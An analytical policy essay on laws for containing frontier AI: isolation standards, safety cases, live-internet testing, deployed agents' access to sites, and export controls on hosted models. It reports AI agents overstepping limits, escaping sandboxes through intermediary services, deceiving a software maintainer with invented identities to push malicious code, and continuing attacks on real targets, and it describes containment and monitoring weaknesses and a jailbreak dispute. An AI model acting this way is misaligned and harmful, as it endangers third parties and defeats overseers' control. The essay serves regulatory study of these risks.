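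Thiergart and colleagues build their design around a limit on outbound data. They would place the weights, and every system that needs direct access to them, in "weight enclaves" inside the larger air-gapped network. Hardware would cap the outbound flow from each enclave, so the limit would hold even if an attempted theft went unnoticed. The design assumes that the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and in the draft they call for other controls where that isn't true. To save capacity, they suggest discarding the model's written reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave, although monitors outside might want to read it.

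The cap would hinder training across several data centres. Data centres that train one model together have to keep exchanging large updates to its weights. Under the draft, any transfer above the limit would have to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this might make training across distant sites infeasible, and they mention daily exchanges of physical media as a speculative alternative.

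The cap does almost nothing to stop harmful commands. A 2-kilobyte instruction (16,000 bits) passes the 10-megabit link in 1.6 milliseconds. Even under the much tighter cap that would stretch theft of the weights to a year, it would take about 64 milliseconds. No practical cap would have stopped the September agent's short questions to a public chatbot. A cap wouldn't protect valuable research ideas either. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can convey some of them.

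### Terms the law would have to define

The law would first have to identify the models it covers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) does this informally. It requires monitoring for all tool-using evaluations and reinforcement learning of models "of Sol capability or higher", and it applies its strictest security rules to OpenAI's Astra models and all cyber-related work. The Sol threshold works for staff who have used the model, but a rival company or a judge could not apply it.

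OpenAI has since suggested basing shared capability limits partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Training compute is easier to verify but is a weak measure of danger. A law could partly make up for this by also covering any test of hacking ability in which the developer has switched off the model's safeguards, whatever the model's size. OpenAI's rule for cyber-related work already depends on the type of activity in a similar way.

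An isolation law would also have to name training, evaluation and internal use separately, or a developer could move a model out of coverage by relabelling the work. OpenAI's September guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, but the July breach happened during an evaluation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and EU rules, applies to models it has deployed externally and only "in some cases" to those it uses internally.

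The safest default is to block every connection not specifically permitted. But a list of permitted websites would not be precise enough. GitHub, where programmers share code, is a reasonable place for a test agent to download a tool, but it is also where AISI's agent submitted malicious code. The permission would have to distinguish reading from writing, so that an agent could download a file without being able to open an account or send a message.

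A law would need a separate rule for intermediary services, because the July agents escaped through a shared software store. A workable definition would treat a service as an external connection if the AI system can reach it and the service can itself reach an outside network. This would cover software stores, the servers that look up web addresses, and stores of saved pages that update from the live web. OpenAI says it now designs its controls so that the compromise of one workload or supporting service cannot, by itself, give unauthorised access to the internet or to other internal networks. A law could adopt that requirement almost word for word, because an inspector could test it by taking over one service and trying to reach those networks from it.

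A boundary around the whole data centre would still let agents inside it coordinate, as those in the July evaluation did. Engadget reports that OpenAI now restricts communication to authorised agents. The law would have to specify whether each test run needs its own boundary. It should require one, except where the test is meant to study cooperation.

Someone also has to control the allowlist. Anthropic and Irregular were both involved in the test environment that they wrongly believed was offline, so the law should make one named person responsible for each environment's connections, even when a contractor runs it. Requiring a second person's approval and an expiry date for each addition would stop temporary exceptions from becoming permanent. Requiring a regulator's approval would be impractical, because OpenAI alone has thousands of researchers building, changing and testing these environments,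 according to an anonymous September post by one of its security engineers.

Records should cover the agent's commands, its attempted and successful connections, and every change to the allowlist. They need to be stored where the agent cannot alter them. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI recommends write-once storage, which prevents anyone from editing a record after saving it. Companies have to keep records for longer than a breach may go unnoticed. Anthropic found in July that its earliest incident dated from April, so a company that deleted its records after 60 days might never have discovered such an incident.

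The party that tests the boundary needs tools at least as capable as the model inside it. OpenAI uses its strongest models for this, but it also chooses the tests and judges the results. Outside testers can correct for that only if they have enough access and can report what they find. OpenAI received a 61-page report after METR and Redwood Research examined its monitoring, while the public got a summary that OpenAI could redact, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The law would also have to set when tests happen. Annual tests would be too rare where developers constantly rebuild environments, so they should test again after every major change to the network and before using any markedly more capable model.

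Finally, a law would have to define when work must stop. OpenAI set a fairly demanding rule in August. If monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. This rule is useful because it calls for a pause when staff are unsure. In September, however, staff took far longer than 30 minutes to stop a run.

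A deadline for people to respond to an alert does not cover a breach that triggers no alert. AISI ended all its runs and isolated the machines within an hour of its alert on 28 July, but the agents' unauthorised actions had begun on 25 July. A law should therefore require the environment to automatically block any connection that is not on a list of permitted ones, and apply the response deadline to suspicious activity on permitted connections.

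### No binding isolation standard so far

No law in force in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union appears to specify most of these terms for frontier models. The closest binding duty is in the EU's AI Act, which requires the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Following the accompanying code of practice is one way to comply. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes the code's security duty as protection against unauthorised release, access or theft throughout the model's lifecycle.

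A regulator can enforce a requirement that uses the word "adequate", but an engineer can't tell from it whether a test environment may have a route to the internet. The emphasis on theft and unauthorised access also protects the developer's model more directly than it protects third parties. In Anthropic's incidents, agents attacked other organisations while the model weights stayed in place.

The code is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that providers may show compliance in other ways. It says the European Commission can use its enforcement powers, which include demanding information and access to models, from 2 August 2026. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the code could still become a minimum standard, and a provider that did less would probably have to explain why. According to the *Code of Practice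 for GPAI* (2025), signatories also accept that they will often need measures at least as good as the state of the art, so the standard can rise as practice improves. If the leading companies all train offline, a live connection will become harder to defend as adequate.

Research prototypes may be exempt from the security duty. HackerOne's *The EU’s GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI*, a security company's summary, mentions an exception for models that developers use only for research or testing before release. OpenAI could argue that the duty never applied to its July prototype. For a model on its way to market, the duty can plausibly cover training, because training is part of the model's lifecycle.

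American standards supply many of the terms such a law would need but leave the important values blank. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that federal agencies must use and private companies may adopt. One control requires an organisation to connect to external networks only through managed points such as gateways and firewalls. Another requires it to prevent data from leaking out and to test for leaks at an "organization-defined frequency". A law that adopted the catalogue unchanged would let each developer choose how often to test. Thiergart and colleagues fill in many of the blank values for AI laboratories but give no interval for leak tests. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has begun work on standards for AI agents, but these too will be voluntary unless a statute, regulation or contract makes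 them compulsory.

The security levels that AI companies often cite come from a 2024 report for RAND, an American research organisation, in which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues proposed five levels of protection for model weights. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by a co-author's company, says that the report identified 38 distinct ways to attack the weights and considered attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states. The 2026 draft is named after the highest level, SL5. Agents got out of Anthropic's test environment, which Irregular also ran, despite Irregular's expertise in preventing theft.

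Thiergart and colleagues say that defences against hostile states overlap substantially with defences against a misaligned model, but the first version of their draft includes no measures specific to a misaligned model. The draft concentrates on work that takes years to plan, such as buildings and special hardware, so that laboratories could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. A legislature that made it compulsory immediately would require equipment that manufacturers do not yet sell. For instance, Thiergart and colleagues note that current commercial AI chips do not meet the draft's requirements.

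The draft's requirements for buildings borrow from the American rules for facilities that hold the most sensitive intelligence. The comparison is helpful for walls, entrances and wireless devices, but less so for the AI itself, because an agent, unlike a classified document, may test every service it can reach for a way out. The comparison also fails on approval. An authority outside the project normally accredits a classified facility, while the draft gives that role to the company's own chief security officer or site security manager. A law that copied only the physical rules would lack outside approval, which companies cannot supply for themselves.

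### Safety cases for containment

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, "should be required" before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. The containment section would describe the sandbox and the attempts to defeat it. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI also wants developers to attack every service the model could access during training, including a store of saved web pages, and to have a system that pauses a run automatically.

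A safety case has an advantage over a fixed rule because developers build their environments differently, and a legislator cannot list every service that might become a route out. It requires the developer to identify those services and state its assumptions about them. After the September incident, OpenAI could therefore tell which of its assumptions had failed.

But a written argument can be wrong, as OpenAI's was. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that developers will struggle to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable. A developer training a new model has limited evidence about what it will try, whereas aircraft manufacturers have decades of data on metal fatigue.

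OpenAI has since made its own procedure stricter. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces a statement in which the company says that intensive attacks on its own containment are now part of the safety cases used to decide whether frontier training and evaluation may proceed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before external release. It also says the July breach showed why developers should not rely on sandboxing alone. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

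All of those reviewers belong to OpenAI or its parent foundation. For a safety case to work as a legal requirement, someone outside the company would need the power to reject it. The law should also end approval when a stated assumption proves false. Under such a rule, the September connection would have ended OpenAI's permission to continue the run, and the company would have needed a revised case before restarting. Instead, OpenAI alone decided when to restart. OpenAI's proposal for shared safety standards, which the Greek site InfoCom reported on 1 December, leaves open how anyone would enforce them and what part governments would play.

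A safety case shouldn't be the only requirement. If the law let developers argue for whatever level of isolation they preferred, regulators would spend much of their time disputing basic precautions. A simpler statute would require offline training by default and use the safety case for the remaining risks.

### Tests that need the live internet

AISI's July tests show why someone would want an exception to a default of no live access. The institute compared two simulated networks on which agents practise hacking, in 122 runs with seven models. It gave the agents internet access to let them download tools and to imitate the conditions of a capable human attacker. It also switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full ability.

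In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent researched the people who maintained an open-source project, invented identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

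AISI's general security monitoring, which was not designed for the test, detected unusual traffic only after the fact. Some of the instructions were also faulty, and the agent wrongly concluded that it could not solve the task within the intended limits. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people or use the internet for other purposes. AISI says staff must now justify internet access for each such test. It is also introducing finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

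Existing criminal law does little to define an acceptable test. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to knowingly gain unauthorised access to a computer, but AISI's staff did not know what the agents were doing. An exception to an isolation law would have to set the conditions for a test in advance.

The tester should have to show why it could not answer its question in an offline environment. AISI gives two reasons for access. The first, the need to download tools, rarely justifies an open connection, because staff can put the necessary tools in a local store before the test. The second, imitating a human attacker, is a better reason, but a replica of a software project, with paid volunteers acting as its maintainers, would reveal much of the same behaviour without involving strangers.

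Where a replica is not enough, the agents should be able to reach only systems whose owners have agreed to take part, because the tester cannot consent for anyone else. GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions had violated its terms of service, and the maintainer had not agreed to take part. The tester should also check that the task has a permitted solution and tell the agent what is out of bounds. Claude Opus 4.7 kept attacking after it recognised that its target was real, so instructions alone are not enough, and live monitoring would need to be able to cut the connection.

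Such conditions could make tests less realistic. A volunteer who expects deception may respond differently from a busy maintainer, and an agent may behave differently if it detects that its environment is a replica. AISI says it had never before seen risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. These are reasons to permit an occasional live test, but they do not justify exposing people who have not agreed to it.

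A government tester would also need permission from someone else. An exception that let AISI approve its own tests would have allowed the July runs to go ahead based on its existing judgement of the risk. AISI has since said that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. A separate public body could set an expiry date on each permission, so the tester would have to justify its tests again for the next generation of models.

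## What may a deployed AI agent do on other people's systems?

A law on released agents has to settle who may allow each connection to an outside system. Three parties can give permission, and people often treat one party's consent as if it covered the others. The *user's permission* is an instruction to act on the user's behalf, often accompanied by the user's password. The *site owner's permission* is the consent of whoever runs the outside system, who usually sets conditions in terms of service and blocks visitors who break them. The *state's permission* would be a licence to make a given kind of connection at all.

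### One errand, step by step

Suppose a customer gives an agent the password to her account at an online shop and asks it to sort out a late order. The shop's terms forbid automated access. The agent logs in, reads her order history and writes to an employee to ask for a refund.

| Step | User's permission | Site owner's permission | Law that applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent logs in and reads the order history | Present | Absent, because the terms forbid automated access | The customer's contract with the shop; computer-misuse law |
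| The agent writes to a member of staff | Present if her instructions cover a refund request | Absent for an automated message, even if customers may write | The same contract; in the EU, a duty to disclose that the sender is an AI |

None of the laws discussed here requires the state's permission at either step.

### The login, and Amazon's case against Perplexity

The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. A company can sue under the Act if a violation costs it at least $5,000 within a year. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI start-up whose Comet browser includes an optional agent called the Assistant. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and stay on the public parts of its site, according to the law firm Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent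 May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Amazon alleged that the Assistant entered customers' accounts without identifying itself. It also accused Perplexity of disguising the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*.

In March 2026, a federal judge in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban pending trial, against Perplexity's AI shopping tools. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted it on 4 August. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, no federal appeals court had previously ruled on whether agents acting for users can lawfully access online platforms.

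The outcome depended on how Comet works. The browser runs on the customer's own computer and requests pages from Amazon as any browser does. The Assistant takes screenshots of those pages and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, reasoned that accessing a computer means entering it, and that under the statute only a person can do that. The Assistant was a tool, so the customer was the one who entered Amazon's computers. Smith added that Amazon's reading might make customers criminals for using the Assistant, and that courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute against liability.

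The ruling gives developers limited protection, because it decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far. Smith left open whether a company might control an agent so closely that the company itself enters the site, and whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, such as tort. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* treats Comet's architecture as critical to the result. Some agents run in the developer's cloud, where the developer's own machines request the pages, so the developer would find it harder to argue that only the customer had entered the site. In an earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, the same court held a company liable for continuing to cause messages to be sent through Facebook after a cease-and-desist letter.

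The Ninth Circuit left its decision in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon can still pursue the underlying lawsuit in the district court.

If the agent in the example works as Comet does, its provider has probably not broken the hacking statute by helping the customer log in. But the shop still hasn't given permission. Smith noted that Amazon could keep regulating access through its terms of service for users, so the shop could close the customer's account or sue her for breach of contract. It is slightly odd that the customer, who has probably never read the terms, bears the risk, while the company that built the agent to log in without the shop's permission may bear none.

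A British court applying the Computer Misuse Act would have to decide whether a customer's access to her own account can be unauthorised only because software logs in for her.

### The message, and the duty to disclose

The EU's rule applies at the next step, when the agent writes to the shop's employee. Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. This duty is binding and has applied since 2 August 2026. The 2026 Omnibus, which postponed other parts of the Act, did not change the duty's substance, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). It gave providers until 2 December to meet a separate duty to mark AI-generated content, but only for systems already on the market.

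The duty falls on the provider, so it applies even when the customer is using the agent privately. The provider need not ensure disclosure where it is obvious to the recipient that they are dealing with an AI, but this exception is narrow. Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026) quotes the official test, which requires that there be "almost no doubt left" for an average person in the likely audience. A fluent email about a late order would usually fail this test.

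The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply the article to agents. An agent should disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting, including when the person it contacts represents a company. A label at the top of an email would be enough, but a sentence in the provider's terms or a digital mark that the recipient can't see would not. Where a provider can't predict whether its agent will interact with people, it should build the agent to identify itself whenever such contact is reasonably likely.

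These guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means. The guidelines also go further than Article 50(1). The Act never uses the word "agent", as Conventus Law points out, and the article requires only that people be told they are dealing with an AI. A provider whose agent said it was an AI but didn't name the customer could therefore argue that it had complied.

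The guidelines also exclude exchanges between machines whose outputs are not intended to reach a person. If the shop replaced its employee with a chatbot, the two systems could agree on a refund without either disclosing that it is an AI. The disclosure duty may therefore cover fewer exchanges as companies automate customer service.

The employee can stop replying once she knows that the sender is an AI, but Article 50 gives the shop no right to forbid the agent from contacting it. A provider also can't be sure that its agent will disclose that it is an AI, since an agent in AISI's July tests posed as invented people.

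The United States appears to have no general federal duty of this kind. A 2018 California law forbids using a bot to mislead someone in the state about its artificial identity in order to promote a sale or influence a vote. The law probably does not cover a request for a refund.

### China's rules and Singapore's framework

China has published several documents on agents in 2026, but most do not bind companies directly. On 8 May, the Cyberspace Administration and two other state bodies issued a set of Implementation Opinions, which Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) describes as guidelines. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, the Opinions distinguish between decisions that only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions that an agent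 may make alone. They also state that users should keep the final say and that agents should not exceed what users have authorised.

The distinction helps in this example because "sort out my late order" might or might not include asking for a refund. A provider could let the agent ask about delivery on its own but require it to check with the customer before claiming a refund. This would settle only what the customer permits, and the shop could still refuse to deal with the agent.

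In June, China's market regulator released a national standard for connecting agents to one another. One of its seven parts deals with identity codes, according to Anews' *China designing identity management system for AI agents* (2026). *Китай создал национальный стандарт для ИИ-агентов с идентификацией и контролем доступа* (Darth Sahara, 2026) describes a system that covers an agent from registration and the issuing of credentials to its calls on outside services. Chinese national standards may be mandatory or recommended. The May Opinions call for mandatory standards in sectors such as healthcare, transport, media and public security, which suggests that this general standard is only recommended.

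China has had binding rules on human-like companion services in force since July 2026, according to Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook*. They cover services people use for company, so they would not obviously apply to a shopping agent that writes to a stranger.

Chinese companies have also made voluntary commitments. The China Internet Association released a self-regulatory pact on agents and personal information in July, as TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026) reports. In November, 20 organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, launched a broader convention. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists trust systems, security and interoperability among the convention's aims. A research institute under the industry ministry led the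 effort, so the companies may feel some official pressure to comply.

Singapore's framework is also voluntary. The government launched it in January 2026 to guide organisations that deploy agents, according to MDDI's ministry announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Bird & Bird's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A Singaporean company could therefore ignore the framework without penalty, but it could not avoid liability under other laws by blaming the software.

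### How a site could recognise an agent

A shop can apply its own rules to agents only if it can tell them apart from people. The usual signal is the *user-agent string*, a line of text that identifies the software requesting a page. Perplexity chose not to send a string that identified the Assistant, which made the Assistant harder for Amazon to block. But the string is unreliable, because any program can send an ordinary browser's string.

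A digital signature is much harder to fake. The agent's provider creates two matching keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. When the agent requests a page, its software uses the secret key to sign the shop's address and the current time. The shop uses the published key to check the signature. Nobody without the secret key can produce a valid signature, and the time stamp limits how long someone could reuse a copied signature. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, began work on such a scheme, called Web Bot Auth, in 2025.

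The signature shows which provider's key signed the request, but not whether the customer authorised it. To show that, the agent could carry a credential from the customer stating what it may do and when its authority expires. The European Commission suggests that EU Digital Identity Wallets, apps in which people store official proof of identity, could hold such credentials for agents. China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for standards on agent identifiers, but Biometric Update notes that the plan does not yet specify how to authenticate them or establish an agent's authority to act.

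An activity log would also record what the agent did on the shop's system. It should contain the customer's instructions, the agent's identifier, and each page the agent requested and message it sent, with times. The shop would keep its own record of identifiers and times, so that an investigator could compare the two after a dispute. If the agent demanded a refund that the customer had never asked for, the logs could show whether the fault lay in her instructions or in the agent's conduct.

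Identifiers would have helped less with the July attack on Hugging Face, because agents that escape a sandbox may also bypass the software that signs their requests. Hugging Face would still have needed OpenAI to find the attack in OpenAI's records.

### Privacy, competition and evasion

A permanent identifier for each customer's agent would let companies and governments link that customer's visits to unrelated sites. Logs could reveal more, since an agent's screenshots may show medical purchases or private messages. To reduce these risks, providers can use a signature that identifies only the provider, so that all its customers look the same, and credentials that differ from site to site for each customer. They can also delete logs after a fixed period, although early deletion would make a slowly discovered breach harder to investigate.

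The shop in the example learns little from an identifier, because the customer has logged in to her own account. An identifier would reveal more about someone who sends an agent to read public pages about an illness. The European Commission's guidance would not expose that reader, because it calls for an agent to name its principal only when it deals with people.

The competition objection is harder to answer, because Amazon launched its own agents in 2025 and a duty to identify agents to Amazon would also help it turn away a rival's product. Perplexity accuses Amazon of protecting its advertising, because agents don't look at ads. EFF, a digital-rights group that filed a brief in the case, argues that users, not Perplexity, operate Perplexity's agent. On this view, a shop has little more reason to choose which agents its customers use than to choose which browsers they use.

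Site owners have legitimate reasons to exclude some agents. Amazon argued that the Assistant created security risks and might pick worse prices or delivery options for customers. The appeals court found Amazon's evidence of both harms weak, but another agent might well be dangerous. A law could require agents to identify themselves and large platforms to admit competitors' agents on the same terms as their own, unless the platforms can show a specific security problem. Site owners would then lose some of the control over access that the court left them.

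An agent can easily evade the rule by omitting its signature, and the shop may then mistake it for a person, since ordinary browsers don't send signatures either. Anyone with suitable hardware can also connect an open-weight model to a homemade browser tool, with no commercial provider to enforce the rule. But a law could bind companies that sell agents to the public, and shops could require a valid signature or a check by the customer before risky steps, such as changing a delivery address. Fraudsters would try to get around these checks, as they do now, but honest providers would have a reason to sign.

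### No general licence for agent connections

None of the American, British, European, Chinese or Singaporean texts described here requires advance government permission for a general class of agent connections, such as logging in to shops, opening accounts or writing to strangers. China's May Opinions come closest, calling on regulators to decide where companies may use agents in sensitive sectors and key industries, and to apply filing requirements, testing and recalls there.

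Filing could amount to prior permission if regulators made it a condition of launch, as they do with registration for some public generative AI services. Even then, they would approve an agent's use in a sector such as healthcare, not each kind of connection it makes. For lower-risk uses, the Opinions rely on companies' own assessments, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation. A shopping agent would probably count as lower-risk, and the shop would still largely decide whether it could log in.

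## When is access to a model a technology transfer that the state can review?

American law has not settled when access to a model counts as a technology transfer. Sending a model's weights abroad fits the ordinary idea of an export reasonably well. Answering a foreign user's question from a computer in Virginia fits it much less well, because the weights never move. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence for both. It withdrew the requirement 18 days later, before any court had ruled on it.

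### How an export control works

An export control requires a company to get the government's permission before it sends certain goods, software or knowledge to certain people or places. In the United States, the Export Administration Regulations cover *dual-use* products, which have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

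An American company that wants to sell a precision machine tool abroad first checks whether the tool is a *controlled item* on a public list that describes products by technical performance. It then considers the destination, the *end user* who will receive the tool and the *end use*. A tool that can go to a German carmaker without a licence may need one if the buyer makes missiles. If the sale needs a licence, the company applies to BIS, and the State, Defense and Energy departments can review the application. The buyer may need a further licence to send the tool to another country (a *reexport*) or pass it to someone else in the same country (an *in-country transfer*).

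The rules also apply to technical knowledge. If an engineer in Ohio shows controlled blueprints to a visiting colleague from India, the law treats this as an export to India, known as a "deemed export", even though the blueprints stay in Ohio. The engineer would need no licence if the colleague were a lawful permanent resident of the United States.

Companies can normally read these rules in advance, but BIS sends an is-informed letter privately to one company. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often before publishing broader restrictions.

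### Why a hosted model is a hard case

Most people use frontier models as a hosted service, sending questions to a data centre and never receiving the weights. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things a government might control: the weights, the outputs and access to the running model.

Access to a model's weights is the clearest case of a technology transfer that the state can review. But a control on weights alone would mainly affect the developer's foreign employees, and Rozenshtein points out that these might include the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

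A control on outputs would apply to a model's answers. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item they cover, so a model's instructions for building a cyberweapon might qualify. Officials would have to specify which answers the control covered, and the developer would have to filter them reliably.

A control on access applies to every use of the model, including both writing an attack program and proofreading a letter. Although this is the simplest order to write, it is the hardest to fit into the existing rules.

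Access to a model can transfer technology through *distillation*, in which someone sends the model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Some of the original model's ability then crosses the border without the weights. Whether this happens depends mostly on volume. A laboratory that collects millions of answers may end up with a competing model, while a user who asks ten questions a day gets only the answers.

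### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. Mythos 5 is unusually good at finding flaws in software, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations. Fable 5 is a version for the public with added safeguards.

On 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report. HealSecurity's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026) adds that the licence requirement covered sending the models abroad, moving them between or within foreign countries, and releasing them to foreign persons inside the United States, including Anthropic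 staff. The requirement would last until BIS revised or rescinded it.

The law firm HSF Kramer says on Mondaq (2026) that the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) and the law firm Mayer Brown's account on Mondaq (2026) mention no such deadline. By midnight Anthropic had disabled both models for all users, according to R Street's *The Fable Fiasco*.

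Anthropic cut off Americans too because it had no reliable way to separate them from foreigners. It might have blocked most use from abroad by internet address, which suggests where a user is. But the letter also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, and an internet address doesn't show a user's nationality.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. The government believed that someone had found a *jailbreak*, a way to get past Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated the jailbreak, that it made a cyberweapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular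 body of code and fix its flaws, and that it had revealed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. Their support is some evidence for Anthropic's view, although many of them presumably wanted the models back for their own work.

A second letter followed on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes its main terms. The letter allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations listed in an annex, and to the foreign employees of both those organisations and Anthropic. Fable 5 remained restricted. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made significant progress and had promised to work with the government on standards for releases, but he didn't explain how the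 company had dealt with the original problem. He also reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

On 30 June the department withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick as saying that BIS had evaluated the "diversion risks" the models now posed. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July. SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* says this happened after nationality checks were introduced, and that Mythos 5 remained open only to approved organisations. Since Lutnick had lifted the licence requirement for both models, any remaining limits must have come from Anthropic's own choice or an informal understanding. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic's privacy policy now permits it to collect data on users' citizenship and nationality, a change that may outlast the dispute.

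### The two powers the department claimed

Lutnick's letter cited section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence" user or use in certain countries, including China and Russia. The letter mentioned that risk, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gave this concern some factual basis.

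But the restriction was far wider than the risk, since it required a licence for a Canadian programmer as well as a Russian intelligence officer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. A hostile agency can hide behind a front company in a friendly country, and the department could cite this to defend the wider rule. But the agency could also register its front company in Delaware, and a rule about foreign nationals would then do little to stop it.

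The letter also cited section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Interim controls suit an urgent order, but the Act provides for them on technologies that the government has identified through a process involving several departments and a public comment period. BIS asked for comments in 2018 on a list of possible emerging technologies that included artificial intelligence, but that category was very broad, and the comments were not about chatbots.

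Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had preceded the letter and that the rules required none, according to S&P Global (2026). He contrasted is-informed letters with licence applications, which other departments review. His answer leaves open whether the government had properly identified frontier models as an emerging technology before applying this section to them.

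### Why treating access as an export was new

Both powers apply only when somebody exports, reexports or transfers an item, so neither covers a hosted model's answers unless providing them counts as one of these. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls if the user received no technology or source code. Mayer Brown says companies relied widely on these opinions, which were still on BIS's website when the letter went out. BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that theoretical or potential access to technology does not "release" it. A Fable user sees the model's answers but not its weights, design or source code.

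The department's best reply is that distillation can turn access into something close to possession. Harvard Law Review compares this to *object code*, the form of a program that a computer executes and people can hardly read. With much work, engineers can sometimes reconstruct readable source code from it, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. By the same reasoning, the Review argues, the possibility of distillation should not make every conversation with a model a release. The comparison is persuasive for ordinary users but weaker for mass querying, which Anthropic itself has warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek have used to extract its models' abilities. This supports controlling mass querying, which the letter didn't mention.

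Rozenshtein's theory about outputs would avoid the question of release, because the user clearly receives each answer. But the letter named the two models without identifying any dangerous kind of answer or the controlled items that such answers would help someone build.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. The bill was still pending when Lutnick wrote his letter. Mayer Brown takes it as a sign that legislators thought BIS needed new authority. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

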